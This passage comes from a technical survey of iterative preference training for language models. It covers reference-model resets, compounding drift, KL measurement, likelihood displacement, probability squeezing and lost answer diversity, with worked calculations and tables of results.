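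The full method scored higher than plain self-rewarding on all five models the researchers tried. The advantage was 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1 on Llama 3.1 70B and almost nothing on Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers also repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment with two outside judges. Despite the clear contrast between chosen and rejected answers, the length-controlled win rate fell between the first and second rounds in four of these seven set-ups. With the larger outside judge, it dropped from 26.6% to 19.9% while the ordinary win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, so longer answers probably explain part of the difference.

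### The case for fresh answers

An old answer may be easy to reject because the model has already learned to avoid its faults. In the commuter example, the model stopped inventing percentages after training. Pairs that use the initial model's answers would keep penalizing invented percentages, while pairs that use fresh answers would target the model's current mistakes. If the latest checkpoint is also the reference model, the margin starts at zero for every pair, so the loss initially gives faults the model has already fixed as much weight as those it still has.

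Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online experiments showed how much stale answers can hurt performance, but both the chosen and rejected answers became stale. Methods with an initial-model anchor keep the chosen answers fresh, so the experiments do not measure the harm from stale rejected answers alone.

Reinforcement learning research offers more evidence on staleness, though it mostly concerns other losses. Many teams run generation and training at the same time to save computation, so the model learns from answers that are some updates old. *GAC* (2026) tested this with GRPO and related methods on reasoning tasks. With answers 16 updates old, existing methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points below the on-policy score of 53.8% on Qwen3-8B. At 32 updates, plain GRPO collapsed. By comparison, the first round alone of the original SPIN experiment took roughly 1,560 updates.

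Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the problem to importance weights, which correct for staleness by dividing an answer's current probability by its probability under the older checkpoint. If every token in a 100-token answer has gained 0.05 in log-probability, the weight is $e^5$, or about 148. In a batch with 99 other answers of weight 1, the update is about as noisy as one from fewer than three equally weighted answers (own calculation). They kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old, partly by lowering the learning rate when a few answers dominated the batch.

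DPO has no importance weights. Its weight on a pair, $\sigma(-m)$, never exceeds 1, so one stale pair cannot dominate a batch through an extreme weight. This is consistent with *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024), which found that online DPO tolerated stale answers better than the other methods it tested. Later work suggests that even reinforcement learning can work with stale answers if the loss suits the data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. GRPO's collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect DPO to fail with old rejected answers. A better objection to using them is that they teach the model less about its current mistakes.

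### Learning from the difference between weak answers

Preference pairs can be useful even if neither answer comes from the model in training. The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025) is that a consistent difference in quality within pairs can improve a model, even when both answers are too weak to be good examples for SFT. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, always preferring the larger model's. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same base using much stronger supervisors, such as GPT-4o.

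T-SPIN's second comparison works on the same principle, with a later and an earlier checkpoint in place of a larger and a smaller model. The hypothesis helps explain why old answers can still be useful after the model has improved. Compared with newer answers, they show a direction of improvement, and DPO can push the model further in that direction. But if the later checkpoint also writes longer or more confident answers, the pairs reward those habits too. Two models of different sizes can also differ in such habits, but those differences do not come from the run itself, so training on them is less likely to amplify the run's side effects.

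### A practical choice

For a short run, the latest checkpoint is a reasonable main source, with some older answers added for contrast. In SPIN-style training, keeping the previous round's pairs requires no extra generation and did better than using the latest checkpoint alone on gemma-2b. The results for using the initial model's answers are stronger, but both T-SPIN and the self-rewarding experiments combined those answers with newer ones, so neither supports replacing the latest checkpoint entirely.

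If a judge is available, it can compare old and new answers and reject the worst, so old answers enter the data only when they are worse. This matters more in later rounds, when the current model's answers have become hard to tell apart. New prompts require more compute, because the initial model has to answer them too.

None of these experiments compares all four sources on the same model with the same number of answers. A team can do a smaller version of that comparison with two training runs. One uses 14 answers per prompt from the latest checkpoint, and the other uses seven from the latest checkpoint and seven from the initial model. If both runs perform equally well from round 2 on, the extra samples explain the gain and the old checkpoint is unnecessary.

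## Setting the reference model and limiting drift

The DPO loss restrains the policy only relative to its reference model. If developers keep the starting model as the reference in every round, β limits drift, which is the policy's total movement away from the starting model. If they reset the reference to the latest checkpoint each round, as SPIN does, β limits only how far the policy can move in each round, and those movements can add up.

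### How drift compounds

Suppose the judge gives every answer a fixed reward $r(x,y)$ and each round trains to its exact optimum. With the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reference, round 1 produces

$$\pi_1(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If $\pi_1$ then becomes the reference, round 2 multiplies its probabilities by the same factor again. After $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\Big)$$

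*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with automatic checkers, proves that T rounds at β produce the same policy as a single round at β/T. For example, three rounds at β = 0.3 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

If a prompt has two answers that are equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, each exact round with a reset multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e$, or about 2.72. The table shows the better answer's probability (own idealized calculation).

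| Reference model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the latest checkpoint | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Starting model kept throughout | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

If the reference model is fixed, every round has the same optimum, so later rounds help only if earlier ones stopped short of it. In practice, earlier rounds usually do stop short, as in SPIN, so the calculation shows what the loss allows rather than what typically happens in a run.

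Taking several moderate steps instead of a single step with a small β lets the model look for better answers between steps. Suppose only 1% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are good, with the same reward gap and β as before. If the starting model writes 30 answers, the chance that at least one is good is 26%. If three successive checkpoints write ten each, the chance is 47% with a fixed reference and 66% with a reset one (own calculation). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* proves that the reset version always beats the single batch under these assumptions. But the proof assumes that each round reaches its optimum even when the samples contain no good answer. In practice, there is then no good answer to reinforce, and any improvement on that prompt has to carry over from training on other prompts.

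*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each exact round with a reset moves the policy closer to the best policy according to the judge. This is reassuring only if the judge is right. Because a reset removes the lasting pull toward the starting model, a judge that slightly overrates some kind of answer can push the policy toward it in every round.

The choice of β limits how far the exact optimum can move from the reference model. The optimum must score at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 10 with a fixed reference and 30 after three resets (own calculation). *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this bound to argue that preference training leaves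 most of a model's stored knowledge in place. The argument needs a much smaller KL than the bound guarantees, because it converts KL into total variation, a distance that never exceeds 1, and the conversion gives no information once KL reaches 2.

### Mixing in the base model

Alami and colleagues tried a compromise in which the penalty has two parts. A share α of it pulls toward the last checkpoint and the remaining 1 − α pulls toward the base model. The two penalties together are equivalent, up to a constant, to a single penalty toward a geometric mixture:

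$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y|x)^{1-\alpha}$$

The mixture's normalizing constant cancels in the DPO loss, just as $Z(x)$ does, so a developer needs only the two models' log-probabilities for each answer, weighted by α and 1 − α.

To see how this limits drift, let $L_t$ be the change in the log-odds of two answers since the start, and let $\Delta r$ be their reward gap. One exact round gives

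$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_T = \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha^T}{1-\alpha}$$

The fraction on the right cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), so however long the run lasts, the policy moves at most 1/(1 − α) times as far as it did in the first round. The table gives the total movement, with the first round counted as 1, based on my own idealized calculation.

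| Weight on the last checkpoint (α) | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 4.46 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 8.03 | 20 |
| 1 (full reset) | 3 | 10 | None |

At α = 0.95, a three-round run moves 95% as far as it would with a full reset, so the cap on drift matters only in long runs.

Alami and colleagues found in 2024 that with α below 0.8, their gemma-2b models stayed too close to the base model and scores barely improved from round to round, so they reported results only for α = 0.95. The theory predicts a weaker effect. In the table, a run at α = 0.8 can still move 81% as far as one with a full reset. The table assumes a fixed reward, whereas SPIN's reward depends on the gap between the human answers and the latest checkpoint's. Allowing for this makes the predicted effect even smaller. The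 run would settle after covering a fraction 1/(1 + λ(1 − α)) of the log-odds gap between the base model and the human answers, which is 98% for α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 (own derivation). Because scores for the lower settings weren't reported, 0.8 is best treated as a rough starting point for that model.

The evidence that the mixture improves on ordinary SPIN is also limited. It comes from charts of MT-Bench scores by category, in which the regularized model did better in humanities and STEM, and in reasoning and role-play by the third round.

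Alami and colleagues also tried to sample the rejected answers from the mixture itself, so that the data would match the reference. Sampling is harder than computing the loss, because mixing the two models' probabilities token by token does not produce samples from a geometric mixture of whole answers. They trained a separate sampler to approximate the mixture, and performance fell from the second round on.

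### Nash-MD

The geometric mixture comes from earlier work on preferences as a game. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed Nash-MD, in which the mixture of current and initial policies serves as both the reference for each step and the opponent to beat. If η is the step size and τ the strength of the pull toward the initial model, the exact update is

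$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\pi_0(y) + \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}}) + c$$

This has the same form as the recursion above, with α = 1 − ητ. Win probabilities differ by at most 1, so the log-odds between any two answers cannot move more than 1/τ from their starting value (own calculation). A larger step size moves the policy faster but does not raise this limit.

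Munos and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, at a rate proportional to 1/T.

They tested an approximate version on text summarization, using reinforcement learning instead of DPO rounds. Every run kept a KL penalty toward the SFT model, and only the opponent varied. A weight of 0.125 on the initial model worked best, beating ordinary self-play in 59% of comparisons. A weight of 0.375 won 54.5%, and 0.25 won only 50.4%, so the advantage over self-play does not vary smoothly with the weight. Training against the initial model alone lost 79% of comparisons to self-play. These results support playing mainly against recent versions, but they don't isolate the effect of a mixed reference in the loss.

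*RSPO* (2025) separates these two roles by adding a regularization term to self-play losses such as SPPO's, so a developer can choose the type and strength of regularization without changing the opponent.

### Keeping the starting model or resetting it

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) directly compared a fixed reference model with a reset one. The researchers trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, another small Google model, to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. Training ran for three rounds, each with new prompts, and a program checked the final answers.

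| Test accuracy, % | SFT model | Fixed reference | Reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.5 | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| MATH | 46.1 | 48.0 | 51.2 |

On both tests, the fixed reference produced less than two fifths of the improvement that the reset reference did (own calculation). The researchers expected the reset reference to do better on the training task and the fixed one to protect other skills better. The training problems were variations on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so these two tests can confirm only the expectation about the training task. The comparison also depends on β. In the exact calculation, a fixed reference with a third of the β would reach the same policy as three rounds with a reset.

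A fixed reference can still allow large gains, as it did in Lanchantin and colleagues' online run on open-ended instructions. They refreshed the reference only for mathematics. A sensible default for other tasks is to refresh it when a checker provides the reward and keep it fixed when a language model or reward model does. A checker's reward is hard to exploit, so letting the trained model move further from its starting point is usually worthwhile. With the other rewards, a fixed reference gives some protection against the trained model exploiting the scoring model's quirks.

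*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that a fixed reference is a problem when the preferred answers are very unlikely under it. If the starting model gives a teacher's answer a log-probability of −200, and training raises it to −150 while the rejected answer's stays the same, the margin at β = 0.1 is 5, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007 (own calculation). The policy then learns almost nothing more from the pair, although it is still very unlikely to produce the teacher's answer. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the weight to 0.5. This problem mostly affects runs with human or teacher answers, since a model's own samples are rarely so improbable.

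Developers can also restart each round from the initial weights. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated DPO exaggerates a personality trait in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It compared a set-up where each round continued from the last checkpoint with one where each round restarted from the initial model. In both, the model that started the round was also the reference. With restarts, neither of the two traits tested (believing oneself lucky and disliking people) grew stronger over the rounds. Restarting changes both the weights and the reference, so it's unclear which one prevented the growth. The result fits the calculation above, because a restarted run can't move further from the initial model than one round allows.

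Resetting also makes one round's errors part of the next round's objective, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which uses merged checkpoints as the reference.

### Updating the reference during a round

Comparisons between rounds usually change both the rejected answers and the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in offline training by keeping the preference pairs fixed and updating only the reference. Its method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ training steps (τ here is a number of steps). The soft update blends a share $w$ of the policy's weights into the reference at every step (the paper writes α for $w$). Neither version permanently pulls the policy toward the starting model, so neither limits total drift.

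They started from a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. I calculated the number of resets in the table from the dataset and batch sizes.

| Steps between hard updates | Resets in the run | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 |
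| 16 | 29 | 26.4 |

The answers never changed, so these gains came from the reference alone. Part of the benefit of a new round may therefore come from resetting the reference, even if the new answers add little. However, the ordinary DPO score comes from another paper whose setup the researchers copied, so small differences in training could explain some of the gap. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, already a capable chat model, hard updates raised the win rate only from 40.3% to 42.8%, and Arena-Hard did not improve.

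The best interval between resets differs widely between models. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, Pythia-2.8B did best with one or two resets per run. With 19 resets, it lost 51% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and won 30%. Across three Pythia sizes and two tasks, two resets or fewer gave more wins than losses in five of six cases, but most of the leads were within the margin of error for 500 comparisons (own estimate).

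Training and generation became unstable when the reference model was updated very frequently, either through soft updates with $w$ = 0.9 or through hard updates fewer than 16 steps apart. Yet soft updates with $w$ = 0.8 scored 27.3% on the Llama base model, about as well as the best hard updates. This is puzzling because at $w$ = 0.8 the reference lags the policy by little more than one step on average (own calculation), so training should be less stable than with a hard update every eight steps.

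Updating the reference added only 3% to 4% to the training time. Ordinary DPO can save some memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which is impossible if the reference changes during a round but still works if it changes only between rounds.

A fixed interval also does not adjust for how fast the policy is changing. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead resets the reference whenever the estimated KL divergence from it exceeds a threshold. This keeps the drift between resets to a similar size, but the total drift can still grow with every reset.

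### Training without a reference

Pairwise Cringe and T-SPIN have no reference model, so nothing in their losses measures distance from an earlier model. Drift depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how quickly the loss flattens once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one. T-SPIN's five stable rounds show that this can work in a short run, but not that a reference is unnecessary in general, because T-SPIN also compares the latest answers with the initial model's, which gives the training another fixed point.

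### Changing β and the learning rate across rounds

If the reference resets each round and β varies, total movement in the exact calculation is proportional to the sum of 1/β over the rounds. Doubling β every round keeps the total below twice the first round's movement, however many rounds follow. Raising β in equal steps (β, 2β, 3β and so on) slows the drift but does not limit the total (own calculations).

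Chen and colleagues lowered SPIN's learning rate in the late rounds and raised β fiftyfold in round 4. They argue that a higher β makes each update smaller, which should steady training as the model approaches the human answers. With a fixed reward, round 4 would contribute less than 1% of the total movement under this schedule (own calculation).

Other teams keep the same settings in every round. *DRIFT* (2025), which builds preference pairs from users' expressions of dissatisfaction, used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one epoch per round. The loss curves of its Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model were stable in both rounds shown, but smooth curves within a round are weak evidence of how far the model drifted in total. Neither this run nor SPIN's compared a changing schedule with a constant one.

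For short rounds, the learning rate probably limits drift more effectively than β. A larger β makes the DPO gradient larger at the start of a round, but RMSProp, the optimizer in both SPIN and DRIFT, rescales updates much as Adam does and cancels most of the difference. β starts to matter once the margins are wide enough to reduce the weights on the pairs, and many rounds end before then. The number of updates matters for the same reason. In the experiments on mathematics agents, the model was tested every 50 steps, and the best checkpoint usually came between steps 150 and 600, within a single epoch.

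### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence from the initial model. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from samples. They let the current policy $\pi_T$ write answers to a fixed set of prompts, compute each answer's log-probability under both models, and average the difference:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log\pi_T(y_i|x_i) - \log\pi_0(y_i|x_i)\big], \qquad y_i \sim \pi_T(\cdot|x_i)$$

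If an answer has a log-probability of −60 under the current policy and −75 under the initial model, it contributes 15 to the estimate of the KL divergence between them. Individual answers can contribute negative values, although the true KL is never negative. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 10, the average over 500 answers has a standard error of about 0.45 (own calculation).

The answers used to estimate KL divergence must be sampled from the current policy at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* defines KL with samples from the policy but estimates it from recent training batches. In offline DPO, other models may have written the answers in those batches, so the estimate can be negative even when the policy has moved a long way. Answers sampled from the initial model measure the divergence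 in the opposite direction and can miss new behaviors that the initial model almost never produced.

Answer length also affects the KL from the initial model. A policy with an average KL of 0.05 per token has a total KL of 10 on 200-token answers and 20 on 400-token answers. Reporting KL both per token and per answer helps to separate longer answers from a real change in style or content.

A team can also measure KL from the previous checkpoint to see how far the model moved in each round. The per-round values do not add up to the total drift. The table continues the example with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1 (own calculation).

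| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better answer | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| KL from the previous checkpoint | 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| KL from the initial model | 0.111 | 0.328 | 0.502 |

The steps appear to shrink quickly and sum to 0.209, but the policy ends up more than twice that far from the initial model. This happens whenever successive rounds push in the same direction. If later rounds reverse earlier ones, the total distance can be smaller than the sum. A run therefore needs to measure both the size of each step and the total distance from the initial model. Keeping the initial model for this purpose takes few resources.

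Papers on iterative training usually report benchmark scores by round, but measurements of KL by round are hard to find. Most evidence on how KL relates to quality comes from single runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of β and measured KL from the SFT model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, the two methods scored about the same. As KL rose, the quality of the DPO models began to fall earlier, while the TR-DPO models reached a higher peak.

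Two runs with the same KL divergence from the SFT model can differ in quality. DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL, yet TR-DPO's answers got better ratings. TR-DPO also gave higher probabilities than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected answers in the dataset. The researchers infer that DPO had moved more probability to answers outside the dataset, which had no preference labels. This explanation fits the ratings, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can list all the other answers and check where the probability went.

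The reason is that KL measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of whether it has improved. In the two-answer example, a policy that gives the better answer 73% of the time is as far from the 50% starting point as one that gives the worse answer 73% of the time. Before using KL to decide when to stop a run, a team needs to compare it with a quality score that was not used in training.

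## Falling likelihoods, lost diversity and lost skills

The margin in the DPO loss rises in almost every run, because raising it is the only way to lower the loss. Like KL divergence, it doesn't show whether a policy has improved. While the margin rises, the chosen answers may become less likely, the model's answers may grow more alike, and the model may get worse at tasks that the preference pairs don't cover.

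### When chosen answers become less likely

In the worked example from the background, the margin reached 0.7 while the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −50 to −48. The margin would also reach 0.7 if the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −50 to −55 and the rejected answer's fell from −52 to −64, but the model would then be about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training.

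Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The displacement is benign if probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Both kinds appeared when they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. As Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

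The cause is how a model picks its next token. It condenses the text so far into a vector $h$ and scores each token $z$ by $w_z \cdot h$, where $w_z$ is that token's own vector. With one-word answers, a DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}}$, so anything the two vectors share cancels. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so the update does not favour negation. In the table, the first number in each vector stands for negation and the second for being a typical short reply. The update moves $h$ by 6 in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, 1) (own illustration).

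| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0) | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1.5) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by 6, so the loss has fallen, yet the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the vectors $h$ over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers:

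$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly. To test the score, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating two answers did not predict the effect.

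Iterative training is especially vulnerable to this problem because both answers in a pair often come from the same checkpoint and grow more alike over the rounds. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers each to unsafe prompts. They always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied, and used PairRM to break ties. Since both models already refused most of these prompts, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO was meant to increase refusals, but it lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

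Adding a likelihood term for the chosen answer, like the one Pang and colleagues used for reasoning, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and raised refusal rates further. This loses a lot of data, and a simpler rule might work about as well here. Training only on pairs with two refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs with two unsafe answers. Removing both kinds would eliminate most of the harmful pairs without any scoring.

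On general chat data, displacement is probably harmless in many cases, since DPO often improves benchmark scores while it occurs. Plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately shows whether it is happening, which a plot of the margin cannot do. If the reference model resets each round, plots of the implied reward restart at zero, so a chosen answer whose log-probability falls by 5 in each of three rounds appears to have three small dips instead of a total fall of 15. Plotting the raw log-probabilities of a fixed set of good answers shows the full decline.

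### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers become less likely, much of their probability goes to whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and trace it to the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $l$ changes the scores by

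$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

The logit of each other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of them moves further ahead of the rest. Suppose tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and D is the rejected one. A step with η = 2 changes the first three to 0.87, 0.09 and 0.03. B and C lose more than half their probability, although the update was meant only to discourage D. If A had been the rejected token, the same step would have lowered it to 0.48 and raised B to 0.37 (own calculations). The damage is therefore greatest when the model already rarely gives the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise links the effect to "easy negatives".

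Ren and Sutherland checked this on small Pythia and Qwen models with fixed preference pairs from public datasets. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen one, except the sequence made of the top-scoring token at each position. That sequence's average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A model with probability this concentrated tends to repeat phrases. They warn that several rounds could worsen this, because a concentrated model would generate the next round's training data, but they did not test it.

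These findings complicate the choice of rejected answers. Fresh answers are likely under the current model, which limits squeezing, but they resemble the chosen ones, which increases displacement. Answers from an old checkpoint differ more clearly from the chosen ones but may be very unlikely under the current model. Fresh pairs with a clear difference in quality should avoid both problems, if the judge can identify enough of them.

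As one remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before starting DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable. The resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary one before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. This extra SFT should help most in a first round on outside data, since a checkpoint usually gives its own samples fairly high probability already. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* instead changes the optimization method so that training favours regions where the loss is less sharply curved.

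### Scoring human and generated answers separately

SPIN can lower the probability of the human answers it is supposed to imitate. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this in the first round of its own SPIN run. The implied reward of the human answers fell, and their margin over the model's answers grew only because the reward of the model's answers fell faster.

Their alternative, SPACE, replaces the comparison within a pair with two separate yes-or-no questions about whether an answer is human or generated. The idea comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns an unknown distribution by telling its samples apart from those of a known one. With $r(x,y) = \log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x)]$ and one generated answer $y'$ for each human answer $y$, the loss is

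$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) + \log\sigma\big(-r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The two cases from the worked example, which have the same loss under DPO, now have very different losses. The loss is 1.39 before training. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer gains 2 and the rejected one loses 5, but rises to 5.01 if the chosen answer loses 5 and the rejected one loses 12 (own calculation).

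If a round of SPACE reaches its exact optimum, the new model matches the human distribution regardless of the previous checkpoint. SPIN does the same at λ = 1 in the stability analysis, so exact rounds of SPACE cannot overshoot. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so the experiments are better evidence. The table shows results for Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat prompts.

| Score, % | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
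|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks: SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Average of ten tasks: SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| GSM8K: SPIN | 37.68 | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |
| GSM8K: SPACE | 37.68 | 41.32 | 45.41 | 45.55 | 45.84 | 46.02 |

SPACE improved in every round and finished above the starting model on all ten tasks. About three quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA, and a similar share of the total came in the first two rounds (own calculations). Generating three answers per prompt instead of one added a point in round 1, but this advantage was gone by round 3, and the extra answers lengthened each round from 4 hours to about 11.

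It is less clear that separate scoring caused the improvement, because SPACE also applies a coefficient of 1 to its log-ratios, while SPIN typically uses 0.1. The main comparison also omits the obvious baseline, SPIN with an added likelihood term. Like SPIN, SPACE assumes that the human answer is always the better one.

### Less varied answers

Training can raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 10%. Its single-attempt accuracy is 30%, and 50 attempts almost always solve both. If training changes these rates to 90% and 1%, single-attempt accuracy rises to 45.5%, but the share of problems solved within 50 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 70% (own calculation). This matters to anyone who samples many answers and keeps the best, as iterative training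 does in every round.

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for such hidden losses. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions (CSQA), math problems (GSM8K and MATH) and Python programming (MBPP). They began with SFT. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem, and they trained it with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Single-attempt accuracy peaked at 3.7 to 9.2 points above its post-SFT level on CSQA and GSM8K, 1.8 to 4.6 points above it on MBPP, and at most 1.4 points above it on MATH. Accuracy levelled off or fell after three or four rounds of DPO.

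They then examined Mistral-7B more closely. For each problem, they sampled 50 answers and measured variety in three ways:

- the share of distinct word sequences, from one to five words long;
- one minus the average similarity of the answers' Sentence-BERT embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning;
- for mathematics, the share of distinct equations.

All three measures fell over the rounds, for both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative SFT also reduced variety, and left slightly less variety of meaning than DPO did.

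To test whether the improved model could solve anything new, Wu, Li and Liu also collected the problems that only later checkpoints got right and gave the model from before DPO up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, so they conclude that training mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for CSQA, where every question has five options and 16 random guesses include the right one 97% of the time (own calculation). It is much stronger for GSM8K and MATH, where lucky guesses are rare.

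To test transfer, they evaluated the models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH at five levels of difficulty. With DPO, overall accuracy rose, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They interpret this as progress on simple problems at the expense of difficult ones. The wider gap alone cannot show that, because they divide the difference in accuracy by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 5% to 6% on the hardest, the gap widens from 0.875 to 0.90 although the model has improved on both (own calculation).

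*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) tracked the variety of answers over six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B. With the ordinary method, variety fell steadily, and it fell faster when the model wrote 50 answers per problem than when it wrote 10. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, while 50-attempt accuracy stayed roughly constant. This fits the idea that training mainly reorders existing answers, and it means that the severe loss in the two-problem example did not occur here.

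Their remedy, DIVE, pools the answers from all rounds so far, removes outliers and picks the most varied set for the preference pairs. The table compares the best round of each method, with 50 new answers per problem in each round.

| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences in correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
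| Variety of meaning in correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy, one attempt, % | 71.8 | 72.2 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| Accuracy, 50 attempts, % | 97.5 | 97.2 | 60.6 | 58.6 |

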